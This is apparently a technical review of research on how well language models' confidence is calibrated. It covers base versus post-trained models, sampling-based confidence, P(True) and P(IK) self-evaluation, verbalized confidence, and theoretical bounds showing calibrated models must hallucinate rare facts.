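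The solved examples in the prompt set the style of the reply, which was a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) a chain of thought. The researchers varied the sentence structure of the full-sentence examples so that the models would phrase the same answer in different ways.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four tests when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. The similar results for the two styles matter because a sentence spreads the probability of an answer over many more wordings. The SimpleQA result is also more impressive than it may seem, because if test writers select questions that some models get wrong, other models with the same misconceptions should tend to look overconfident on them.

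The figures for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how large the differences between styles can be. They are smoothed ECEs:

| Model | Base: phrase | Base: sentence | Base: reasoning | Post-trained: phrase | Post-trained: sentence | Post-trained: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
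| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The calibration errors above 0.9 are suspicious. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate, so these post-trained models must have been nearly always sure and nearly always marked wrong. Some of that may be an artefact, because the researchers discarded phrase-style replies in which a model had started reasoning anyway, and the remaining replies may not be typical. Qwen models were especially prone to reasoning in this way. The last column is easier to believe, and it shows lower errors for the post-trained models than for the base models.

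Base models were well calibrated on GSM8K when they answered immediately, even though its word problems require several steps. A question can therefore be hard to answer correctly without making the model's immediate guesses hard to predict. This weakens the suggestion that code-davinci-002 was badly calibrated on HotpotQA because it had to combine several facts, and it makes strict grading a somewhat more likely explanation. However, the two studies also measured confidence differently.

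Very short replies may not need repeated sampling. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested 15 base models and their post-trained versions on 419 general-knowledge questions. Their prompt asked for as few words as possible and supplied an opening bracket for the answer, which left little room for different phrasings. People graded the replies. Several measures from a single reply, including one based on the average entropy of the most likely tokens, were well calibrated, and post-training improved some of them. This is weaker evidence than the sampling results because entropy is not a probability of being right, so a rescaled entropy may happen to match a model's accuracy on one set of questions but not on an easier one.

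### Which stage of post-training does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and the fine-tuned model after further training with DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory and agrees with He and colleagues' result for the same model on MMLU.

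Zhu and colleagues found nearly the reverse in the original Llama 7B. Supervised fine-tuning generally worsened its calibration, and in almost every run calibration got worse with each of three passes over the data. Subsequent reinforcement learning did not worsen it further.

The training data may explain much of the disagreement. Alpaca, the set that harmed calibration most, consists of instructions that a GPT model generated from only 175 starting examples, so many of them resemble one another. An equally large sample of conversations written by volunteers did less damage. As in the toy-task experiment by He and colleagues, the model may have fitted a narrow set of instructions well and become miscalibrated on everything else. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter did very little damage. Zhu and colleagues also used an adapter for the reinforcement learning, which may be why that stage looked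 harmless.

The loss function is therefore only part of the explanation. In the 2025 version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration specifically to reinforcement learning, but in the abstract of the 2026 conference version they refer to instruction tuning in general.

### Whether a model can foresee its own answers

According to the theory, a base model should be calibrated when it can easily learn to predict its own answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, using all three styles of reply and five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

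For each of the 15 combinations, they sampled 50 answers per question and trained a small LoRA adapter to produce those answers immediately. For the chain-of-thought style, the adapter had to give the answer that the reasoning would have led to, without writing out the reasoning. The training data included the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

On 2,000 questions held back from training, they then measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual answers:

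$$\text{gap} = \text{adapter's log loss on the model's answers} - \text{entropy of the model's answers}$$

The entropy is the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, so a gap of zero means the predicted probabilities exactly match how often the model gives each answer. If a model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, the entropy is 0.611. An adapter that predicts 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.633, so the gap is 0.022.

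Combinations with a small gap also had a small calibration error, as the theory predicts. The large gaps and errors occurred in the chain-of-thought replies and in the smallest model's replies when it answered in sentences.

This is less convincing than 15 separate confirmations would be. Chain-of-thought replies differ from direct ones in many ways, including length, and any of those differences could produce both a large gap and a large calibration error. The smallest model's sentences are more informative because they involved no written reasoning, yet the model still had trouble predicting its own answers and was poorly calibrated.

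### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, their accuracy was higher than their semantic confidence. This happens because the measure takes the most common sampled answer as the model's answer, and that answer can be right without making up a large share of the samples.

Suppose a model works through a word problem 50 times. It gets the correct answer, 72, in 20 attempts, and the other 30 are spread over a dozen wrong numbers, none appearing more than four times. The model's answer is therefore 72, but its semantic confidence is only 0.4. If the most common answer is right on 95% of such questions, the model is underconfident by 55 percentage points. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead.

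If a solution has six steps and the model gets each one right 86% of the time, all six are right in about 40% of attempts. Mistakes at different steps lead to different wrong numbers, so the correct answer is usually still the most common one.

The figure of 0.4 is accurate for a single attempt, which has a 40% chance of being right, and is too low only as a confidence in the answer that wins the vote.

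Raising the probability of the winning answer from 0.4 to 0.95 on these questions would lower the average loss by about 0.70, about thirty times as much as correcting the probabilities of answers that were assigned 70% but were right 60% of the time. Pretraining doesn't achieve this improvement because the model would have to start favoring lines of reasoning that end in 72 at the first word, before it has worked out that the answer is 72.

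Cao and colleagues found that base models' continuations became too random as the texts grew longer, which fits this account. They also found that instruction tuning reduces this randomness, and that the largest tuned models have too little of it. The post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested also erred in both directions when they reasoned, with underconfidence on GSM8K and overconfidence on OpenMathInstruct-2.

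Zhang and colleagues had found high confidence in Llama base models after written reasoning. The apparent contradiction arises because they measured confidence at the end of a single line of reasoning. Once a model has written an argument for option B, the letter B is the obvious continuation, even if the model would have produced an argument for C on another attempt. Repeated sampling exposes that disagreement because each attempt starts again from the question.

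Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, came to a more favorable conclusion about reasoning. They collected 685,000 responses on science and mathematics questions and found that agreement among ten long answers was a well-calibrated measure of confidence. Three features of their design make this compatible with the underconfidence of base models:

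- They left base models out of this part of the study, because these models did not follow the long-answer tasks well enough.
- On multiple-choice questions, they asked about each option separately. A model could only accept or reject it, so the more common verdict always had at least half the samples, and wrong answers could not scatter.
- They summarized each reliability diagram by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model whose accuracy was always 20 points above its confidence would get a perfect correlation.

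Müller and colleagues also point out that agreement between samples fails as a measure when a model makes the same mistake every time. Sampling measures how consistently a model gives an answer, but checking whether that consistency is justified requires an answer key.

### The Pythia study of model size and training time

Two years before these sampling experiments, Zhu and colleagues used Pythia to follow calibration through pretraining. Pythia is a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Its developers also released 154 checkpoints of each model, saved at different points in training.

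Zhu and colleagues tested the models on three tasks without repeated sampling. In the first, a model predicted the next token at a random position in ordinary text. In the second, it predicted the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, a rough test of factual knowledge. The preceding text fixes the wording, which mostly avoids the "It's Paris" problem. The third task was MMLU with lettered options and five solved examples.

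| Task | Larger models | Longer training (1.4-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | ECE below 0.1 at every size, with little difference between sizes | ECE soon low and then stable, while accuracy kept rising |
| Names | accuracy and calibration both clearly better | very poor at first, then much better |
| MMLU | accuracy near chance throughout, but ECE fell steadily | accuracy barely rose, but ECE fell until a rise at the last checkpoint |

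The next-token results show that a model can become calibrated long before it has finished learning. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) confirmed the low calibration error in newer models with a different test. They recalibrated the next-token probabilities of 45 checkpoints, including Pythia and Qwen models, and the log loss on held-out text fell by less than 0.34%.

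The MMLU results are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the larger models' confidences fell into a lower, narrower range, and suggested that these models might be more aware of their own limits. A simpler possibility is that the larger models have weaker preferences for particular answer letters, which would bring them closer to a predictor that is calibrated only because it guesses uniformly, giving every option 25%. For example, suppose two models each get 26% of four-option questions right and are overconfident throughout. The one that gives its top option 45% on average has an ECE of 0.19, while the one that gives it 30% has an ECE of only 0.04.

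Calibration improved steadily with size in Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5 (which is not purely a base model), but the first Llama models did not always follow this trend.

### Why size helps in some measurements

Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between size and semantic calibration in base models that answered directly. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish full training details. Calibration error did not fall as accuracy rose.

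This is consistent with the studies that found larger models better calibrated, because size can lower calibration error in several ways and not all of them apply to every test. One way is by reducing an error that small models already have, which requires that error to be large enough to reduce. The direct-answer errors of the Qwen3 base models above are 0.031 or less, which leaves little room for improvement, and the same is true of next-token prediction in Pythia. The smaller Pythia models were much worse calibrated on names and on MMLU.

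Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show why a larger model can be better without being better calibrated. For a perfectly calibrated model, the log loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss}=\underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{randomness of the text}}+\underbrace{I(Y;X\mid q_X)}_{\text{information the model misses}}$$

Here $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the next token, and $q_X$ is the model's prediction. The first part is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. The second is the information about the next token that is in the text so far but missing from the model's prediction. A larger model can reduce the second part while calibration stays perfect.

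Calibration error can also fall because accuracy rises while confidence stays the same. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) documents this for confidence that models state in words. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, so the larger models were better calibrated only because they were right more often. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.6 when it is right 30% of the time and 0.1 when it is right 80% of the time.

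This mechanism matters less for base models that answer directly, because their sampled answers spread out when they are unsure. It could still affect tests in which a small model's confidence comes from a habit, such as a preference for one letter. The benefit of size also depends on the measure. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier studies repeatedly found larger models better calibrated, but it found only mild and inconsistent improvement with size when it measured how robust confidence estimates are to changes in language.

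Size may also affect calibration indirectly, through a model's ability to predict its own answers. In the adapter experiment, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had trouble predicting its answers when it responded in sentences, but the larger models did not. A larger model might therefore be calibrated on a wider range of questions, even if it is no better calibrated on easy ones.

Long texts seem to benefit least. Cao and colleagues propose that a base model goes wrong when it generates something it saw only once in training, and that the probability of this depends on how common rare items are. In ordinary prose, new rare items keep appearing as the training set grows, almost as fast as the model learns the old ones. Computer code has fewer of them. The group's measurements roughly match this account. A tenfold larger model reduced the error by about 10% on prose and by about half on code.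 The three Qwen3 base models in the table don't show whether mathematical reasoning is more like prose or code, since the error fell only from 0.230 to 0.202 as the model grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters.

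## Asking models to judge their own answers

A researcher can show a model a single answer and ask whether it is right, instead of sampling repeatedly and checking how much the replies agree. Repeated sampling takes dozens of replies per question and can mislead when a question has many right answers. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in programming tasks, where their larger models solved harder problems but often wrote several different correct programs. Disagreement between samples therefore became a less reliable sign of failure as the models grew.

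### P(True) on a model's own samples

The model first samples an answer to a question at a temperature of 1. It then receives a new prompt containing the question, the sampled answer labeled as a proposed answer, and two lettered choices for whether that answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the letter for "true".

This test has the same format as the true-or-false test with supplied answers, but a model's own answers are harder for it to judge. When Kadavath and colleagues had models of different sizes judge one another's samples, models of every size were best at sorting the smallest models' answers into right and wrong. The prompt doesn't identify the proposed answer as the model's own, so the test is "self-evaluation" only in the sense that the same model produced the answer.

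Without solved examples from the task being tested, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Kadavath and colleagues call this condition zero-shot, although the prompt for their charts contained six handwritten examples, three with true answers and three with false ones. The 52-billion-parameter model still discriminated between right and wrong answers, giving noticeably higher values to the right ones. On arithmetic, almost every sample got a P(True) above 50%, whether right or wrong.

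Putting 20 judged examples from the same task in the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less. This is likely because the examples show roughly how often proposed answers on the task are right, which helps a model set its overall confidence but not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Showing the model several of its samples

Kadavath and colleagues also tried a prompt that lists five of the model's sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas" before asking about one of them. They tested it on five kinds of task:

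| Task | What the model must write | Effect of seeing five samples |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | a short fact | clear improvement |
| Lambada | the missing last word of a story passage | clear improvement |
| Arithmetic | a number | clear improvement |
| HumanEval | a Python function | smaller improvement |
| GSM8K | a full solution to a word problem | smaller improvement |

The list may help partly by letting the model count repeated answers. If three of the five ideas are "Thomas Jefferson", the prompt contains a rough estimate of the model's semantic confidence. Two programs or two written solutions are rarely identical, so counting is much harder on HumanEval and GSM8K, where the improvement was smaller.

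Combining the list with 20 examples gave the best Brier score on every task. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size. Brier scores on code and word problems do not show the same improvement with size, because the smallest models failed almost all of these problems. A model that always fails can get an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

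### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is an estimate of whether the model will answer a question correctly, made before the model proposes any answer. A base model does not produce this estimate by itself, so Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the network, called a value head, and trained it together with the rest of the model.

To make the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them against the answer key. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They trained with log loss, which is lowest for this question when P(IK) is 2/3. The theory of proper losses therefore predicts good calibration on questions like those in the training set. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated in the larger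 models.

P(IK) estimates how often a model will answer a question correctly, which isn't always a measure of knowledge in the everyday sense. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three quarters of the time, so its correct P(IK) is about 0.75 even if it has not learned what "composite" means.

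The harder test was to train P(IK) only on trivia and then use it on other tasks. The table compares this with training on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, Lambada and writing Python functions. GSM8K was in neither training set. All figures are for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test | AUROC: trivia training | AUROC: four-task training | Brier: trivia training | Brier: four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
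| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is the clearest case of discrimination transferring without calibration. P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, even better than it ranked trivia questions, but its Brier score was 0.194. A calibrated predictor with the same AUROC would have a Brier score of about 0.11 at most, if the scores for known and unknown questions followed bell curves of equal width. Training on arithmetic as well removed most of the error but raised the AUROC by only 0.06.

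Discrimination did not always transfer, however. On Lambada, the trivia-trained P(IK) ranked questions only a little better than chance, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 from a constant prediction of 50%. The uncertainty term of the Brier score cannot exceed 0.25, so the calibration term must be at least 0.18, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of at least 0.42 between P(IK) and the share of questions the model knew. The gap arose because P(IK) was low for nearly every Lambada passage, including those the model completed correctly.

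These Brier scores slightly exaggerate the errors because Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. A P(IK) of 0.6 is exactly correct for a question the model gets right 60% of the time, but it still gets a Brier score of 0.16 under this rule. The calibration charts avoid this problem, and they also show poor calibration on new tasks, mostly underconfidence. On GSM8K, training on four tasks instead of one improved calibration but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

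P(IK) did respond sensibly to extra information that was absent from its training. The largest model put its chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013 at 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints for solving a word problem also raised P(IK), while hints from a different problem lowered it. Hints containing mistakes still raised it, but less than good hints did.

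### Two low calibration errors with different meanings

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured P(True) on supplied MMLU options and found similarly low ECE for two base models, 0.021 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.027 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models' Brier scores differed more, at 0.188 and 0.099 respectively.

Gemma's Brier score is almost exactly 0.1875, the score it would get by giving every answer a probability of 25%. Under Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, this means its resolution was no larger than its calibration term, which the low ECE suggests was tiny. Unless confidence and accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points in some confidence groups, accuracy varied across the groups by only about four points around the average of 25%. A calibrated model with so little variation must have given most answers a probability close to 25%.

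Llama's score is 0.088 better than the constant forecast, so its resolution is at least that large. Accuracy therefore varied by about 30 points around the average across the model's confidence levels. Its P(True) separated many true answers from false ones, and the probabilities were about right at each level.

Gemma chose the right letter on 49% of the same questions, so it had some information about the answers, but its P(True) values hardly reflected that information. Its low ECE also depends on the share of proposed answers in the test that were true. If half had been true, the same values near 25% would have been about 25 points too low.

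### Confidence written in words

All six base models in that study were much worse calibrated when they had to write down how sure they were. The table gives the results for each model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored the seven confidence phrases, from "very low" to "very high", as evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

| Base model | Percentage: ECE | Percentage: Brier | Phrase: ECE | Phrase: Brier |
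|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.317 | 0.316 | 0.287 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.173 | 0.141 | 0.275 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.454 | 0.418 | 0.412 | 0.360 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.404 | 0.338 | 0.359 | 0.281 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.456 | 0.393 | 0.345 | 0.306 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.521 | 0.447 | 0.336 | 0.294 |

Only the percentages from Llama 3.1 70B did better than a constant estimate of 25%, and no model's phrases did. Much of the error was overconfidence. Because only a quarter of the answers were true, underconfidence can add at most 0.25 to the ECE. The larger Gemma model had an ECE of 0.521, so at least 0.27 of it must come from percentages that were too high.

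A base model can learn to write calibrated percentages, though. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. They trained it only on addition, subtraction and similar problems, then tested it on one set of multiplication and division problems and another of questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100.

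On the questions with several answers, the written percentages had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant forecast chosen on the training set. The probability GPT-3 assigned to its answer did worse, at 0.374, presumably because the model spread its probability over the many acceptable answers. On multiplication and division, the answer's probability did better, scoring 0.104 without any training, while the written percentages scored 0.155, about the same as the constant forecast.

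Lin and colleagues tried putting solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning GPT-3. The model was visibly miscalibrated at first, but it began to improve at 25 examples, and with 50 it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version. They calculated each confidence as a weighted average of the five most likely tokens, so this result again relies partly on the model's probabilities and not just on what it wrote. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that pretraining checkpoints stated their confidence poorly without training, so they fine-tuned adapters to do it.

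The wording of the confidence labels seems to matter little. In one version of the arithmetic experiment, Lin and colleagues replaced labels such as "lowest" and "highest" with arbitrary first names, and the fine-tuned model did very slightly better. It had learned to match each label to a level of accuracy, which need not have much to do with how people use words for confidence.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

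The training labels in that experiment raise a problem for all of these methods. Lin and colleagues labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, even the correct answer "10 × 10 = 100" received a low confidence label. A model could do well on such labels by recognizing which kinds of question are hard.

Many questions are hard for every model, and a model's confidence can be well calibrated even if it reflects only this shared difficulty. For example, almost any model is less likely to answer correctly when asked for the name of a minor medieval bishop than for the capital of France. Self-knowledge in a stronger sense would require the model to have information about its own chance of success that another capable model could not infer from the question.

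Lin and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with a simple formula that used only the number of digits, the operation and how the numbers were written. On multiplication and division, the model's Brier score was 0.127 and the formula's was 0.177. On the questions with several answers, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.290 for the model and 0.297 for the formula. The model had therefore learned more than these shortcuts, but the comparison does not rule out that it relied on subtler signs of difficulty.

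Kadavath and colleagues ran a more direct test on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different pretraining data. They trained P(IK) for each model on trivia, then looked at the 650 questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

| Which model answered correctly | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 0.463 | 0.409 |
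| B but not A | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher values to the questions it could answer itself. General difficulty cannot explain this pattern, because the two models' values moved in opposite directions. But the differences were only about six points, while a fully informed model's values would have moved from near 0 to near 1 on these questions.

They also trained each model to predict the other's success. In predicting A's success, both models reached an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's, model B reached 0.872 and model A reached 0.846. On average, a model's AUROC for predicting its own success was only 0.013 higher than the other model's.

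### When one model predicts another's success

Later studies of post-trained models also found that models have little advantage in predicting their own correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

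These accuracies are weak evidence by themselves because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well. When the prompt also included the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter.

Their strongest evidence comes from training one 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight different models. On Gemma 3 27B's answers to MMLU questions, this model had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 for a predictor trained only on Gemma's own record. Much of what predicts one model's mistakes therefore also predicts other models' mistakes.

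Different models tend to fail on the same questions, so they can predict one another's success well even if each also has some private information about itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) estimated that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. They studied three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success on a question from the internal activity that the question produced in that model or in another one.

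Across all questions, a model's own activity gave little or no advantage. On questions where two models disagreed, it gave an advantage of about 5% for factual recall but no consistent advantage for mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that each model retrieves facts from its own memory. Whether a model has stored a particular fact depends on its training history, while the difficulty of a calculation is largely visible in the problem itself.

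### The same model at different stages of pretraining

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to base models by comparing a model with earlier and later versions of itself. They used OLMo 3 and Marin, open models whose developers released checkpoints from pretraining. For each pair of checkpoints, they collected the questions that one answered correctly and the other did not, which they call a contrast set. For Marin 8B on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, each usable contrast set had about 600 of the roughly 5,000 questions.

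Confidence here is the total probability of the most likely meaning among a model's top ten candidate replies, which makes it close to semantic confidence. Exactly one of the two answers to each question in a contrast set is right, so the researchers adjusted the two confidences, $p_1$ and $p_2$, to take account of this:

$$\tilde p_1=\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)}$$

If both checkpoints are 80% confident, each adjusted value is 50%. If the first is 90% confident and the second 60%, the adjusted values are about 86% and 14%.

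The table shows how well these confidences separated right from wrong answers. The fourth column gives the AUROC of a rule that ignores confidence and always favours the later checkpoint. The last column gives the share of questions on which the checkpoint with the right answer was also more confident, with newly learned and newly lost questions weighted equally and ties counted as half.

| Model and test | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, contrast sets | AUROC, favouring the later checkpoint | Right checkpoint more confident |
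|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.733 | 0.627 | 65% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 | 0.741 | 0.633 | 67% |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.823 | 0.783 | 63% |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.735 | 67% |
| OLMo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 | 0.808 | 0.712 | 68% |
| OLMo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 | 0.754 | 0.653 | 66% |

For Marin on Jeopardy, the AUROC fell from 0.886 on all questions to 0.760 on the contrast sets. Even 0.760 overstates how well the model judged its answers, because the later checkpoint was usually the one with the right answer, and always favouring it gives 0.735. The last column is a fairer measure. A confidence that depended only on the question would score 50% there. The model scored 67%, so its confidence did change with what it could answer, but not reliably.

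Part of the fall is expected, since the questions that a model starts or stops answering correctly during training tend to be ones it was never very sure about. To test how much of the original 0.886 reflects question difficulty, Wang and colleagues assigned later Marin checkpoints the confidences that an earlier checkpoint had in its own answers, without using the later answers. These copied confidences still had an AUROC of 0.831 on the full set of questions. Their AUROC on the contrast sets was exactly 0.5, because both checkpoints received the same confidence on every question.

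A fixed ranking of the questions can therefore reproduce most of the discrimination that base models show on an ordinary quiz. Measuring calibration does not reveal this, because the ECE of the models' confidences over all questions was low, between about 0.02 and 0.07.

An outside judge can do worse on a larger model. The predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models matched the best adapters on the smallest model's contrast sets, with an AUROC of 0.808 against 0.795 on TriviaQA. For OLMo 3 32B, it scored 0.727 against 0.827. Wang and colleagues found that the predictor itself more often lacked the right answer on the larger models' contrast sets. It seems to have detected many of the smallest model's mistakes by having the right answer, which is a different skill from detecting what another model has learned.

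### Many ways to be calibrated on one test

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned adapters to state a confidence for each answer. They trained one adapter on OLMo 3 7B when it was 10% of the way through pretraining and another on the finished base model. On the finished model's TriviaQA answers, the two adapters had similar AUROCs of 0.870 and 0.885. On the 10% checkpoint's answers, the first adapter had an AUROC of 0.860 and the second had 0.671. The adapters must have relied on different features of the model, which testing on the finished model alone would not have revealed.

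In a deliberately extreme version, the researchers trained one adapter on correct labels for one checkpoint and random labels for another. This generally made the adapter perform badly on the second checkpoint without hurting its performance on the first. Many different rules can therefore produce good confidence estimates on one set of answers, and only some of them depend on what the model has learned.

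Similar differences appear when the subject changes. Wang and colleagues used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, to compare the models' own confidences, which need no training, with adapters trained on earlier checkpoints' answers to TriviaQA questions.

| Model | Own confidence: AUROC | Own confidence: ECE | Trivia-trained adapter: AUROC | Trivia-trained adapter: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.738 | 0.087 | 0.805 | 0.090 |
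| Marin 8B | 0.736 | 0.078 | 0.739 | 0.187 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.751 | 0.048 | 0.774 | 0.108 |

The adapters ranked biomedical answers at least as well as the models' own confidences did, but they were less well calibrated, clearly so for two of the three models. P(IK) showed a similar pattern when it moved from trivia to arithmetic. By contrast, the ECE of the models' own confidences was only a little higher than on TriviaQA, but their AUROC fell from about 0.9 to about 0.74. A base model's probabilities may therefore stay roughly calibrated in an unfamiliar subject while becoming much less useful for picking out its mistakes.

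## Controlled training corpora: rare facts and contradictory answers

A benchmark cannot show whether a base model has a truth bias, because testing for one requires knowing how often each answer appears in the training text. The developers did not control the text's contents, and outsiders seldom know them in full. The true answer is also usually the most common one, so a model with a truth bias and a model that matches frequencies will mostly get similar results.

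Researchers can separate truth from frequency by writing the training text themselves. They decide how often each answer appears, train a model on the text and compare its probabilities with the known frequencies. Many use biographies of invented people, mainly because no fact in such a biography can be worked out from the others, which limits the test to memory, and because researchers can control the frequencies while keeping the language fairly natural (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025).

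### Facts that appear only once

A calibrated model will produce falsehoods even when trained on an error-free corpus. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, that no rule connects to one another. If the training text does not mention such a fact, a model cannot distinguish it from the many equally plausible false statements.

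The result depends on the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of times the text states a fact. If a text gives Einstein's birthday five times, Curie's three times and two other people's once each, the monofact rate is 2/10, or 20%.

This rate is the Good–Turing estimate of how often new text will state a fact that the training text lacks. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only mention of its fact and so would be new to a reader of the other nine. The next statement should therefore have about a 20% chance of being new.

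Suppose that 20% of future statements will be new, and that there are a million plausible statements the model has not seen, of which 1,000 are true. To match the text, the model must give these million statements a total probability of 20%. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so it spreads this probability evenly. Since 99.9% of the statements are false, almost all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. The model could avoid this by repeating only statements it has seen, but it would then give them 100% of its probability when they make up only 80% of the text.

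The theorem turns this argument into a lower bound on the rate of falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{falsehoods} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{false statements}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. Miscalibration here runs from 0 to 1. It is zero if, among all statements the model generates with the same probability, the average probability in the text is also that value.

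The bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Without the equal-frequency assumption, the bound weakens as the corpus grows and, as *Innovation* (2026) notes, eventually becomes vacuous.

The bound also applies separately to each type of fact, so it predicts different rates of falsehood in different subjects. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or in the titles of published articles, which usually appear many times. Models still make such errors, but these errors must have other causes, such as limited capacity.

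### The birthday example

The 2024 bound is too loose for birthdays, a natural example of arbitrary facts. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the bound's third term is 300/364, or 0.82, much larger than a monofact rate of 0.20.

Kalai and colleagues proved a tighter version in 2025 that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{falsehoods} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

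where $N$ is the number of training examples and δ is the measure of miscalibration introduced with the theory. If the monofact rate is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the middle terms come to about 0.02. A model with a δ of zero must then give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The paper also proves that some calibrated model does no worse than about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact. With only a million examples it would guarantee just 8%.

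These percentages apply to questions drawn the same way as the training examples, so famous people come up more often than obscure ones. The rate of falsehoods would be much higher for questions about obscure people alone.

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A frequency-matching base model would scatter its answers similarly, with very low semantic confidence in any one date. A model can therefore produce many falsehoods and still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

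### What δ measures

For birthdays, the threshold in δ is 1/364. The model gives some answers a probability above this threshold, and δ compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training text, with both totals averaged over all questions.

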